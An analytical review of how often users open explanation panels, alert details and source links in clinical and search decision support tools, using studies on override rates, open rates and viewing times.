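# Why explanation panels and alert details go unread in deployed decision support tools

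## Explanation panels, alert reasons and how their use is counted

A decision support tool is software that gives a person a warning, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Most of the evidence about these tools comes from hospitals and general practices, where a program might check a new prescription against the patient's other drugs or estimate the chance that someone on the ward has sepsis. Child welfare agencies, insurers and web browser makers also use them. Many of the tools give reasons for their output. Some print the reason on the warning itself, while others put it in an explanation panel, a part of the screen that often appears only after a click or hover.

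The practice of attaching reasons to a system's advice goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, and to the expert systems that followed it (programs built from the rules of human specialists). Designers hoped that explanations would earn users' trust, according to *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), which covered 217 studies. Early explanations were often little more than a log of the rules the program had applied. Non-experts struggled to follow them, and in many cases they were useful only for debugging. By 1993 nearly everyone assumed that such systems needed explanations, but Dhaliwal objected in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* that nobody had evidence that people used them.

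This invented but ordinary case illustrates what "using" an explanation involves. Near the end of an appointment, a family doctor orders a painkiller that interacts with an antidepressant the patient already takes. A box opens over the prescribing screen and warns of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the signalling chemical serotonin. The box has buttons to cancel the order or continue, and a small link marked "more information". The link opens a paragraph on how the interaction works and which patients are most at risk. The doctor presses "continue" four seconds after the box appears.

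The box is an interruptive alert because it blocks the doctor's work until the doctor answers or closes it, whereas a passive alert appears on the screen without blocking anything. Pressing "continue" is an override, because the doctor goes ahead against the alert's advice. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in American primary care from 2009 to 2011, examined 496 overrides and judged 158 of them inappropriate. In 34 of the inappropriate overrides, the drug combination raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome.

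### From display to decision

For the paragraph behind the link to affect the prescription, the tool must first show the reason or at least the link to it. The doctor must then notice it, open it, read it and finally act on it. Opening it is unnecessary when the alert itself displays the reason. Acting on it might mean cancelling the order or lowering the dose. Keeping the order can also count, if the doctor weighed what the paragraph contained.

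Losses compound from step to step. Suppose the tool always shows the link, and at each of the four remaining steps 80 percent of the doctors who get that far continue. Only 41 percent (0.8⁴) reach the end, so most of the explanations have no effect even though no single step looks like a failure.

Users can notice an alert without reading it fully. In *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design*, 33 doctors answered survey questions about their alerts. One reported always reading them, while another reported scanning them very quickly without reading them fully. An observer with only the screen recording might well have counted both doctors as readers.

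Doctors also often open an alert without acting on it right away. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did just after they opened passive alerts. They went straight to the patient's record after 208 of 616 openings (34 percent). The share was 55 percent for alerts that recommended a medication (17 of 31) and 28 percent for alerts that only gave information (125 of 445). The low figure for informational alerts is hard to interpret, because the logs look the same whether a doctor read the alert carefully and correctly saw nothing to do or opened it and looked away.

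A user can also act on an alert without reading the reason for it. The doctor in the example could have cancelled the order because the box looked serious, without clicking the link. Counting cancelled orders would then make the explanation look successful.

### Three measures

Most of what researchers know about these steps comes from usage logs, the automatic records of what a screen displayed and what the user clicked, with times. Researchers derive three main measures from them:

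open rate = times users opened the explanation ÷ times it was available to open

override rate = overridden alerts ÷ alerts shown

viewing time = the moment the alert closed − the moment it appeared, in seconds

The open rate is the closest measure of whether people look at reasons. It records only whether a panel was opened, not whether the user read it, and a panel can stay open while the user talks to the patient. It also doesn't show why a panel stayed closed, because users who never noticed the link and users who decided not to open it both count as zero.

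This measure is also rare. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) collected the metrics reported in 22 systematic reviews of medical alerts. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, ten reported acceptance rates and two reported response times. None of the metrics counts how often anyone opened or read a reason, so much of the argument about unread explanations has to rely on override rates, which measure something else.

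An override rate measures only the final response to an alert as a whole. Treating a high rate as proof that the alerts are useless assumes that users read them and found them irrelevant. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, reject that assumption for overloaded users. Members of the same group shadowed doctors on ward rounds and saw them override most alerts and rarely read the content.

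An override also doesn't show that the prescriber left the reason unread. Baysari and colleagues point to an observational study in which some overridden alerts were still useful because they prompted a conversation with the patient. The sample of 496 overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in their practices, among whom careless clicking would seem most likely, yet reviewers judged 338 of the overrides (68 percent) to be appropriate. That rate doesn't show how many of the clinicians read the alerts and knew better, and how many dismissed them unread and happened to be right.

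The definition of an override also varies. Ray and colleagues include simply not responding to an alert that nobody has to close, so a passive alert that a doctor never saw can be counted with deliberate refusals. People also disagree about what makes an alert successful. In the interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the hospital's administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and have a high acceptance rate. An alert that nearly everyone overrides could therefore meet the administrators' criteria but not the clinicians'.

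Viewing time, which the medical literature calls dwell time, is the best evidence on reading, but it is mainly useful for showing that someone did not read a warning in full. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word warning takes 15 seconds, so a user who closes it after three seconds has not read it all. A longer time doesn't show that the user read it, because someone who closes it after 40 seconds may have answered the telephone in between. Even a short time is ambiguous when the user has seen the same alert many times and recognises it at a glance. Baysari and colleagues note that a better layout produced faster responses in experiments, so a shorter time does not necessarily mean less attention. Passive alerts have no proper viewing time because users don't have to close them.

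In one experiment, 127 students without prescribing experience entered drug orders in a hospital's training system and answered the alerts that came up. The time a student spent on an alert had no association with whether the response was correct. The students were novices handling fictional patients, so the result is weak evidence of how doctors perform, but it is a reason not to treat time spent on an alert as a measure of comprehension.

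### Counting with an asthma tool

A usage rate can depend as much on the choice of denominator as on what users do. *Use and acceptability of an asthma diagnosis clinical decision support system* (Daines, Canny and colleagues, 2024) reports on a diagnostic tool placed in ten Scottish general practices for up to six months. The tool estimated the chance that a patient aged 5 to 25 had asthma. Clinicians had to think of asthma first and start the program themselves. One page gathered the symptoms and history, partly from the patient's record, the next displayed the probability, and a further page recommended next steps. That last page gives no reasons, so it is only a stand-in for an explanation panel. The log is still useful because it counts both events and people at every stage.

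| Event in the log | Times | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Tool opened | 313 | 75 |
| Probability calculated | 165 | 25 |
| Recommendations page opened | 122 | 25 |
| Result copied for the patient's notes | 89 | 20 |

Divide the 122 openings of the recommendations page by the 313 sessions, and the open rate is 39 percent. Divide them by the 165 calculated probabilities, and it is 74 percent. The second figure fits the definition better, since the tool tailored its recommendations to the probability and had none to offer before it had calculated one. The first answers a different question, namely how often starting the tool led anyone to its advice. (Both assume that nobody opened the page twice in one session, because the log counts events.)

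Counting people gives different figures again. Twenty-five clinicians opened the recommendations at least once. They were 33 percent of the 75 who ever started the tool and 27 percent of the 94 who could have used it. Someone summarizing this one small dataset could therefore accurately report anything from 27 to 74 percent, depending on what they counted.

The table also shows where clinicians stopped. Fifty started the tool but never got a probability, and the number who got a probability matches the number who reached the recommendations. If each session produced at most one probability, those fifty account for no more than 148 sessions, about three each. Some may have been trying the software out, as one nurse remembered much of the early use as trial and error. Whatever their reasons, they would not have seen a redesigned recommendations page, yet a designer who had only the 39 percent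 figure would have focused on that page.

The published table lists the 122 events under "Diagnosis page read", but the description beside that label makes clear that the log recorded the page being opened. Opening and reading are easy to confuse, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell that the page may not have been read.

When an alert fires repeatedly during a visit, its completion rate depends on whether visits or alerts are counted. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* defines the rate per encounter, as the number of visits in which a provider did what the alert asked divided by the number in which the alert fired. If an alert fires five times during a visit, and the provider postpones it four times and then completes it, the rate is 100 percent per encounter but 20 percent per alert. Both are correct, but a comparison between two hospitals that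 count differently would be worthless.

### Curious users and lost users

More detailed logging does not remove the ambiguity. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues built a dashboard for checking whether a job-matching algorithm treats groups of applicants fairly. It displays four fairness metrics. Hovering over a value shows a one-sentence explanation, and clicking it opens a detailed graph. Seventy people, half human resources staff and half job seekers, used the dashboard in a single online session while the software logged their hovers, clicks and page visits. They also took a test of how well they understood the metrics and the overall score.

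The logs did not correlate with test scores, with how well people thought they understood the tool, or with how taxing they found it. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that this is because some users hover out of curiosity and others because the screen confuses them, and both leave the same trace. A high count can therefore reflect either engagement or difficulty. Low counts are also ambiguous, since several participants hurried through the tutorial out of overconfidence and had not understood the tool.

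Asking people what helped them was no more reliable. Twenty-eight participants named the page of general explanations among the most helpful parts, and they averaged 45.0 percent on the test against 45.3 percent for everyone else. Seven named a graph of causes as the most helpful part, but only two of them had used it for its intended task. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of whether a participant could identify the worst-treated group. This seems to conflict with the prescribing experiment, where time predicted nothing, but that experiment timed a single alert rather than an entire task. The session used synthetic data and carried no consequences, so it cannot show how often people consult explanations at work. It does show that a click count needs to be paired with other evidence of what the user was trying to do.

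### An account in terms of cost and benefit

The simplest account of why the doctor leaves the link alone treats opening it as a purchase that costs seconds. Let p be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the explanation will change the decision, and v the value of that change. Let t be the seconds that opening and reading take, and w the value of a second at that moment. The doctor opens the explanation when

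p × v > t × w

As an invented example, if a second of a doctor's time is worth 5 cents and the paragraph takes 20 seconds to read, the explanation costs a dollar. If changing the prescription would be worth 200 dollars, opening the explanation is worthwhile when p is above 1 in 200. A doctor who has seen this alert 300 times and never changed an order can reasonably put p below that. A full waiting room raises w, a run of false alerts lowers p, and placing the panel two clicks deep raises t. On this account, a low open rate may be no one's fault, because many explanations are not worth opening.

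Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by the expected improvement it brings to a specified decision. In their medical example, a physician chooses whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The best policy is then to do a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 0.5. Suppose the physician's initial estimate is 0.7. An explanation that moves it to 0.6 has no value for the decision, because the physician does the biopsy either way. An explanation that moves it to 0.4 reverses the choice and raises the expected score by 0.1, from 0.4 with a biopsy to 0.5 without one.

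Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation the software computes from the case's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, since such a reasoner has drawn every conclusion they support. Real doctors have not drawn every conclusion. Any benefit they get from an explanation comes from help in using information they already have, so it depends on what they know and how much time they have.

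The idea that effort governs the use of explanations comes from research on expert systems. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of mostly empirical work on those systems, Gregor and Benbasat combined a cognitive-effort perspective with theories of learning and argument. They concluded that people will not use an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. People want one when something looks anomalous, when they wish to learn, or when they lack knowledge they need for the problem. Gregor and Benbasat advised providing explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, and otherwise through hypertext links.

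Experiments from the period are consistent with parts of the inequality. On the effort side, Mao, in *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, gave 55 accounting professionals and students one of two financial analysis systems that held the same information. One offered explanations through hypertext and the other through linear text. Computer logs showed that the easier access through hypertext significantly increased requests for deeper explanations among both novices and experts. On the benefit side, *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) reports a field experiment in which 41 people used a working system for personal financial planning. They consulted explanations more when the problem required them to contribute to the solution.

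Dhaliwal's own experiment, with 80 novices and experts, is harder to explain this way. Expertise affected which types of explanation people used, but not what proportion. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, listed agreement with the system as another likely influence. In the experiment, people used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all, and more when their agreement was moderate. Low use makes sense under strong agreement, because a reason for what someone already believes will rarely change the decision. But strong disagreement is an anomaly that should send people looking for reasons. It may be that users who are sure the system is wrong expect no explanation to help, so p is low there too, but that argument was made after seeing the result.

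Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this more deliberately in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, and the effect grew when the explanation was easy to check. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced blind acceptance. A cost-benefit account predicts these results. However, the experiments measured agreement with wrong answers, which is evidence about reading and checking an explanation but doesn't show whether people would have clicked to reach one.

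The account also leaves out some reasons people skip panels. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people seek information partly to act better, partly to improve their picture of the world, and partly for how it will make them feel. Someone may skip a panel about a tool's limitations because it would be unpleasant to read, however little time it takes. People also misjudge the benefits. A user who trusts the tool too much, or wrongly believes they already know how it works, will underestimate p and has little chance of discovering the mistake without opening the panel.

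The inequality is therefore a way to organise the evidence, and nobody has shown that people decide this way. A usage log can give a rough value for t, but it doesn't record p, v or w. With three unmeasured quantities to adjust, one can fit the inequality to almost any behaviour after the fact. It can be tested when something changes one quantity and leaves the others roughly the same, as when a hospital moves the same text from behind a link to the alert itself.

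## How often people open explanations that sit behind a click

A trial in Dutch general practice comes close to giving a plain open rate from everyday work. In *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) tested a tool for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Anticoagulants, which make blood clot less readily, prevent many of those strokes, but doctors often fail to prescribe them when the guideline calls for them. The tool calculated each patient's stroke risk from the medical record and showed the doctor a notification during contact with the patient if the treatment departed from the guideline.

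The notification was a passive alert, a title of one to three words in a floating window. Clicking the title opened a pop-up with background information, a recommendation, and buttons to accept or decline the advice. Over nine months of logged use, the notification appeared 3,848 times and doctors opened it 188 times (5 percent). They pressed one of the buttons 76 times, accepting the advice 32 times and declining it 44 times.

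The other 112 openings ended without an answer, though doctors may still have followed the advice in some of them. Neither button changed the patient's record, so a doctor who read the advice, agreed with it and wrote the prescription had no practical reason to press "accept".

Arts and colleagues randomly assigned whole practices to one of three groups. Doctors in the control practices received no notifications. In one intervention group, doctors could decline the advice with a click, while in the other they first had to type a reason. The doctors who had to type a reason opened 22 notifications, accepted two and declined five. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the doctors who could decline with a click opened 166, accepted 30 and declined 39.

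These numbers don't establish that the text box put doctors off. The box was inside the pop-up, so doctors saw it only after opening the pop-up. Arts and colleagues also merged the two groups for their main counts and don't report how often each group saw the notification, so neither group's open rate can be calculated. Once a pop-up was open, doctors answered 42 percent of the time without the text box and 32 percent of the time with it, but two more answers from the smaller group would have closed that gap.

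The box was meant to collect doctors' reasons for departing from the guideline, but only one of the five entries gave a usable reason. The other four were either complaints that the tool had missed the patient's warfarin, itself an anticoagulant, or unrelated to the guideline.

### Five percent of what

The 5 percent is the share of notification displays that were opened, and the same patient could account for many displays. Arts and colleagues also report 0.07 clicks per consultation. With 188 openings, that implies about 2,700 consultations and an average of about 1.4 displays in each.

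A rough count by patient gives a different result. The intervention practices had 522 patients with atrial fibrillation, but about half already had the treatment the guideline recommends, so the tool had nothing to display for them. The 3,848 displays were therefore spread over about 250 patients, or about 15 each, and the 188 openings average about 0.75 per patient. Doctors probably opened the notification more than once for some patients, so the share of patients for whom it was opened at all is probably below 75 percent, though the totals don't show how far below. A doctor who opens the notification the first time, decides for good reasons against an anticoagulant, and ignores the next 14 displays for the same patient has an open rate of 7 percent without having been careless.

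Click rates also varied widely between doctors. Some of the 39 in the trial never clicked on the notification, and others clicked on nearly every one they saw. A 5 percent average could come from 2 doctors out of 40 opening everything and the rest opening nothing, or from all 40 opening one in twenty, and the two cases would need different remedies.

Use of the pop-up was highest in the first month and fell steadily over the following eight. Doctors may have lost interest. They may also have opened it less because the same rule triggered every notification, so after a few openings they knew roughly what the pop-up would contain, and opening it again was less likely to change a decision. The log can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because both would produce a decline.

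Each doctor saw the stroke notification 0.45 times per working day, or about once every two days. That figure covers only one rule, so it doesn't show how many notifications a doctor faced in total and can't rule out alert volume as the problem. A second trial, with 15 rules per group, was running in the same software at the same time, and its notifications appeared in the same window. The stroke notification competed with them from the top of the list.

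The five percent open rate reflects interest in the recommendation as well as the explanation, because the pop-up contained both. Doctors who didn't click saw only the short title. If anything, this should have raised the open rate, because people generally have more reason to find out what a tool advises than why. Other Dutch doctors used a similar tool even less. Arts and colleagues cite an evaluation of NHGDoc, a decision support tool in 65 percent of the country's general practices, that put its usage as low as 0.24 percent.

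### Detail behind a visible score

CONCERN, an early warning system in American hospitals, shows its conclusion on the patient list and puts only the detail behind a click. It uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to estimate whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, because nurses who are worried about a patient check on them and write things down more often. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, describe a green, yellow or red icon that every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see when they log in. The software updates the score every hour, and double-clicking the icon opens a screen with details of the prediction. Their trial found fewer deaths among patients whose teams could see the icon.

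The system's developers counted 2,572 launches of that screen by 393 users. Nurses made 59 percent of the launches. Day shifts accounted for 89.9 percent, and acute care units (wards other than intensive care) for 83.5 percent.

These figures have no denominator, but the trial's intervention group had 33,024 hospital stays. Using that as a rough denominator gives about 0.08 launches per stay, or one launch for every 13 stays.

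The counts of launches and stays may not cover the same patients. The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2021 at one health system and from October 2021 to October 2022 at the other, and the launches may come from a different period or from only some of the hospitals. If the log covered only half of the trial's stays, the rate would be about 0.16 launches per stay. Rossetti and colleagues also excluded 18,156 stays across both groups, including those of patients in palliative care, and staff could have opened the screen for some of these patients. Adding a proportional share of the excluded stays to the denominator would lower the rate to 0.06. Since one stay can have several launches, the share of stays in which anyone opened the details can't be higher than the launch rate. Even at a rate of 0.16, nobody on the team opened the details in at least 84 percent of stays.

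Each stay offers many chances to click, because the icon appears after the patient's first 24 hours in hospital and several people see it every day after that. The number of launches per display would therefore be far below the 0.08 per stay. That measure would be a little unfair to users, since many displays must have been green, and a green icon gives people little reason to ask for details. Launches per yellow or red icon would better measure whether people look for reasons when the tool gives a warning, but the launch counts don't include how often each colour appeared.

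The percentages also depend on how many units and staff of each type there were. Acute care units made up 28 of the 37 units that displayed the score, or 76 percent, so their 83.5 percent share of launches is not far from what an even spread across units would produce. It doesn't show that intensive care staff were uninterested. Similarly, nurses may have made most of the launches simply because there were more of them.

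The difference between day and night is harder to dismiss. If the shifts were 12 hours long, as is typical in these hospitals, the day shift covered half of the hours but had nine times as many launches as the night shift, even though patients can deteriorate at any hour. Fewer prescribers work at night, which would account for part of the gap, and teams may open the screen mainly when they discuss patients together during the day. The log records the time of each launch but not what prompted it.

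*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) analyzed log files and outcomes from the trial's four hospitals. It used launches of the detailed screen to test whether clinicians looked more closely at some groups of patients than at others. Launches did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. This is evidence against large differences, but small ones would be hard to detect with so few launches per stay.

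### Links to general knowledge

An infobutton is a small icon beside a drug, diagnosis or test result in a patient's electronic record. Clicking it opens online reference material selected to fit the patient, the setting or the task. This material covers general medical knowledge, such as how a drug affects the kidneys, but not why a model rated a particular patient as high risk. Infobuttons are therefore not explanation panels, but they are a useful comparison because they have been on clinicians' screens for years and certification rules for American record systems require them.

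Cook, Teixeira and colleagues (2016), in *Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records*, reviewed the research up to July 2015 and found 17 studies that measured use or effects in enough detail to examine closely. Infobutton use ranged from 0.3 to 7.4 times per month per potential user. Assuming 20 working days a month, that is between less than one click every three months and about one every three working days.

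The average per potential user includes everyone who had the icons on their screen, even people who never clicked. An average over active users alone would be higher. Neither average accounts for how many chances people had to click. A doctor who opens 15 records a day for 20 days, with ten infobuttons on each record, would have 3,000 chances in a month, and even 7.4 clicks would be an open rate of 0.25 percent.

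Such a low rate is normal for a reference link, though it would be poor for an alert. The icon is there for when doctors have a question, which they usually don't. Those who click tend to be satisfied, and in three of the studies, users answered their clinical question in more than 69 percent of sessions. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it is little evidence of what the other potential users would have gained from clicking.

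Five studies in a review by Cook and colleagues compared infobuttons, which tailor links to the patient or task, with ordinary untailored links, and people used the infobuttons less in all five. *Optimization of infobutton design and Implementation*, a systematic review, covers studies in which links to familiar resources raised users' satisfaction and links to a specific subsection of a drug's reference page made searching more efficient, but neither change increased usage.

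The cost-benefit inequality doesn't easily explain that result. A link to the right subsection reduces the time it takes to get an answer, so more people should think it worth clicking. The inequality could still hold if people decide based on how long they expect an answer to take. Someone who gave up on infobuttons two years ago because the pages were long won't learn that the pages have improved unless they click one. If this is right, improvements to the material behind a link will mostly benefit people who already click it.

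### What doctors say they open

None of these logs shows how the seriousness of a warning affects opening. A Swedish questionnaire addresses this, but it relies on doctors' own reports rather than recorded clicks. In *Pharmacotherapeutic actions related to drug interaction alerts*, Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2024) surveyed 55 hospital interns and 69 doctors training in family medicine. Their record systems display alerts from Janusmed, the national drug interaction database. A D alert means that doctors should avoid the combination. A C alert means that they can manage the interaction, for instance by changing a dose, and a B alert means that its importance is uncertain or varies.

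These alerts are closer to a true explanation panel than the Dutch pop-up is. Without clicking, a doctor can see the expected consequence, the database's recommendation, the severity and the strength of the evidence. A single click opens the background, the mechanism and the references.

Tukukino and colleagues asked how often the doctors opened these details, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and counted an answer of 4 or 5 as usually opening them. Of the 95 who answered, 56 (59 percent) usually opened them for D alerts and 29 (31 percent) for C alerts. Among the 85 doctors who answered a question about strength of evidence, 37 said they opened details only when studies in people supported the interaction, and 18 said they also opened them when the evidence was weaker.

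The Swedish figure of 59 percent is a share of doctors and the Dutch figure of 5 percent is a share of displays, so they can't be compared directly. But even on the cautious assumption that doctors who "usually" open the details of D alerts do so half the time, and that the others never do, the open rate for D alerts would be about 30 percent, six times the Dutch figure.

Part of that gap could be real. D alerts are the most serious kind, but only a minority of alerts are Ds. The questionnaire included a fictional 73-year-old patient whose ten drugs triggered 11 alerts: one D, seven Cs and three Bs. With a mix like that, the open rate across all alerts would depend far more on how often doctors open C alerts than on how often they open D alerts.

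The figures may also be high partly because doctors overstated how often they open the details. They filled in the questionnaire during an educational day, just before a lecture on drug interactions, a setting that favours diligent answers. More than a fifth of the participants left the question about severity blank. If none of them usually opens the details, the figures fall to 45 percent for D alerts and 23 percent for C alerts. There was no log to check the doctors' answers against.

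The ranking is more believable than the reported rates. Exaggeration alone could produce the ranking only if doctors exaggerated more about D alerts than about C alerts. They might, since skipping the details of a severe warning is more embarrassing to admit. The simpler explanation is that they use the letter to decide when a click is likely to be worthwhile. They can see the letter without clicking, and it gives some indication of both how likely the details are to matter and how much is at stake.

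### Source links in AI assistants

When a language model answers a question from documents it has retrieved, the answer often includes links to them. These source links show where a statement supposedly came from so that the reader can check it, whereas an explanation gives the reasons for the tool's output, for instance by listing the inputs that most affected a risk score. If the model cites the right document but misstates its contents, the reader can follow the link to find evidence of the mistake, but not the reason for it.

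The source of a summary usually contains information that the summary leaves out, so a source link can help even an ideal reasoner, unlike the explanations covered by Guo and colleagues' proof. One might therefore expect people to open source links fairly often.

Google users hardly ever open the sources cited in AI-written search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18 percent) produced an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. Of these summaries, 88 percent cited at least three sources. Users clicked on a cited source on 1 percent of their visits to pages with a summary.

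The researchers had to infer the clicks, since the tracking software recorded only which addresses people visited and when. They ran each search again in April and compared the next address the person had visited with the first three sources in the summary. This method could miss clicks. For example, it ignored any source after the third, and a summary collected in April could cite different pages from the one the person saw in March. It could also count a click on an ordinary search result as a click on the summary if the same page appeared in both. These errors are unlikely to change the finding that people rarely click. If the researchers missed two out of every three clicks, the true rate would still be only 3 percent.

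*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a more technical account of the same data, reports that some of the sources were themselves behind a click. A desktop browser highlighted up to three sources beside the summary, but a phone might show none until the user pressed "Show more", so some phone users needed two clicks to reach a source. The 1 percent figure doesn't separate sources shown immediately from those hidden behind "Show more".

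Chapekis and colleagues also found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the form and length of the search and each person's habits, although observational data can't prove that the summaries caused it. People who saw a summary were still willing to leave the page for another site, but they did so about eight times as often through the ordinary results as through the summary's sources, which they clicked in 1 percent of visits.

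The cost-benefit account can explain this. The typical summary was 67 words long, which takes about 17 seconds to read. Opening a source, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the summary could easily take longer than that, and for most searches little depends on the answer. Tasks in which a wrong answer is dangerous would be a better test of whether people check sources.

Scout, an assistant at Duke University's health system, answers questions about a single patient's record. Each claim in its answer has a citation, which users can click to open an "evidence card" with the original note or data point. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and August 2026. In about 40 percent of the tasks, users asked for a summary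 or synthesis of the record.

The measures Yeh and colleagues list for these tasks include who requested them, what users asked for, how long the answers took and what each one cost, but not how often users opened the evidence cards. Yet the hospital's rules rely on users checking the output. Users can save a prompt for personal use without central approval, as long as they validate the output every time. By August 2026 they had saved 752 such prompts and run them 15,322 times, while only two prompts had gone through the full approval process. For nearly all of the rest, a clinician's own check was a main safeguard, and the published figures don't show how often clinicians did it.

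In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for hospital discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team corrected the prompt before anyone used it for patient care. An evidence card would have exposed the mistake only to someone who opened it and knew how to read the note.

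An open rate for evidence cards could understate how much doctors check. Scout can attach many citations to one answer, and a doctor who opens two out of 20, an open rate of 10 percent, may have checked the only two claims that mattered. Doctors can also check an answer in the patient's ordinary record without opening a citation. In the earlier trial of Scout by Gao, Balu and colleagues, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, the 20 participants were told to verify their work either in Scout or in the record. They finished their tasks in about six minutes, including any checking, compared with nearly ten without Scout. That time doesn't show how much people check on an ordinary day, when nobody has just told them to.

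Usage counts from other hospitals also don't show how often people check the answers they get. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital that 1,028 people used for 14,910 conversations in five months. These counts are evidence that clinicians find the assistant worth asking, but they would be the same whether users checked every answer or none. Voluntary feedback can't supply the missing information, since users gave less of it once the pilot had ended and the tool had become routine.

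### Why the rates do not average

The figures differ in what they count and in what a person could already see before clicking.

| Tool | Visible without a click | Behind the click | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch stroke-prevention tool | Title of one to three words | Background and recommendation | 5% of displays |
| CONCERN | Coloured risk icon | Details of the prediction | About 0.08 launches per hospital stay (estimate) |
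| Infobuttons | Icon beside an entry in the record | General reference material | 0.3 to 7.4 uses per potential user per month |
| Swedish interaction alerts | Consequence, recommendation and severity | Background, mechanism and references | 59% of responding doctors say they usually open D alerts, 31% C alerts |
| Google's AI summaries | The answer and often some sources | The cited web page | 1% of visits |

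Across all of the logs, family doctors, hospital nurses and members of the public left the great majority of notifications, prediction details and source links unopened. The only high figures come from doctors describing their own habits. Users in all of these settings could keep working without clicking, so the low rates may not apply to a reason printed on an alert that blocks the screen. None of the studies measured whether people who clicked then read what they had opened.

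Averaging the figures would require a common unit, and the choice of unit can change how a tool ranks. The Dutch doctors saw 0.45 notifications per working day and opened 5 percent of them, or about 0.4 per doctor in a month of 20 working days. That puts the stroke-prevention tool near the bottom of the range for infobuttons. Its opening rate per display would probably be far higher than theirs, because infobuttons appear much more often. A monthly count is useful for estimating how much reading goes on in a practice, and a rate per display for judging how likely a single notification is to be opened.

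Even the two figures that are already percentages of times shown don't produce a meaningful average. The simple average of 5 percent for stroke notifications and 1 percent for Google searches is 3 percent. Dividing total clicks by total displays gives about 2 percent (counting each Google search as one visit), because there were over three times as many searches as notifications. A larger sample of searches would bring that result closer to 1 percent even if doctors' behavior stayed the same.

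## Alert override rates and the seconds spent on each alert

An interruptive alert stays on the screen until someone answers it, while a doctor can leave a notification or a risk icon unopened for months. Usage logs for interruptive alerts therefore record a response to nearly every one, and sometimes how many seconds it took. This makes override rates much easier to find than open rates.

Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a lower rate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers overrode 60 percent of 24,849 interaction alerts. A committee had already pruned the rules behind those alerts to reduce false alarms, so prescribers were overriding a fairly select set of warnings.

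In a much larger study, *Safer prescription of drugs*, Pons-Mesquida, Oms-Arias and colleagues (2021) analysed 67.2 million new prescriptions that 6,411 primary care doctors in Catalonia wrote between 2016 and 2018. PREFASEG, the tool that checked the prescriptions, raised 4,379,866 alerts, about one for every 15 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 28 percent of them. A single screen showed the severity of the problem, its cause, the risk to the patient and any alternative treatments, so missing explanations can't account for the low acceptance rate.

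"Accepted" here means that the doctor did not prescribe the drug. Some PREFASEG alerts recommend only a lower dose or a follow-up test, and a doctor who follows that advice and prescribes the drug counts as having rejected the alert. The 28 percent therefore leaves out some doctors who followed the advice, and it may include others who dropped the drug for an unrelated reason.

Doctors accepted 31 percent of alerts in 2016 and 26 percent in 2018, while the yearly number of alerts rose by half, from 1.17 million to 1.77 million. Acceptance fell in all nine categories of alert, so a shift towards categories with lower acceptance can't fully explain the drop. But the rules within each category changed from year to year, so doctors were not answering the same alerts throughout. The number of accepted alerts still rose, from about 363,000 to 458,000. That increase of about 95,000 equals 16 percent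 of the 597,000 alerts added.

Severity made little difference to whether doctors accepted PREFASEG's alerts. The system used red for alerts based on warnings from the Spanish medicines agency, which concerned drugs that the patient should not have at all. It used orange for drugs that call for caution in people aged 75 or over. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the red agency alerts and 28 percent of the orange ones. Swedish doctors had reported opening the details of severe interaction alerts more often than those of milder ones. These findings could both be true, since a doctor can look into a serious warning and still decide to prescribe.

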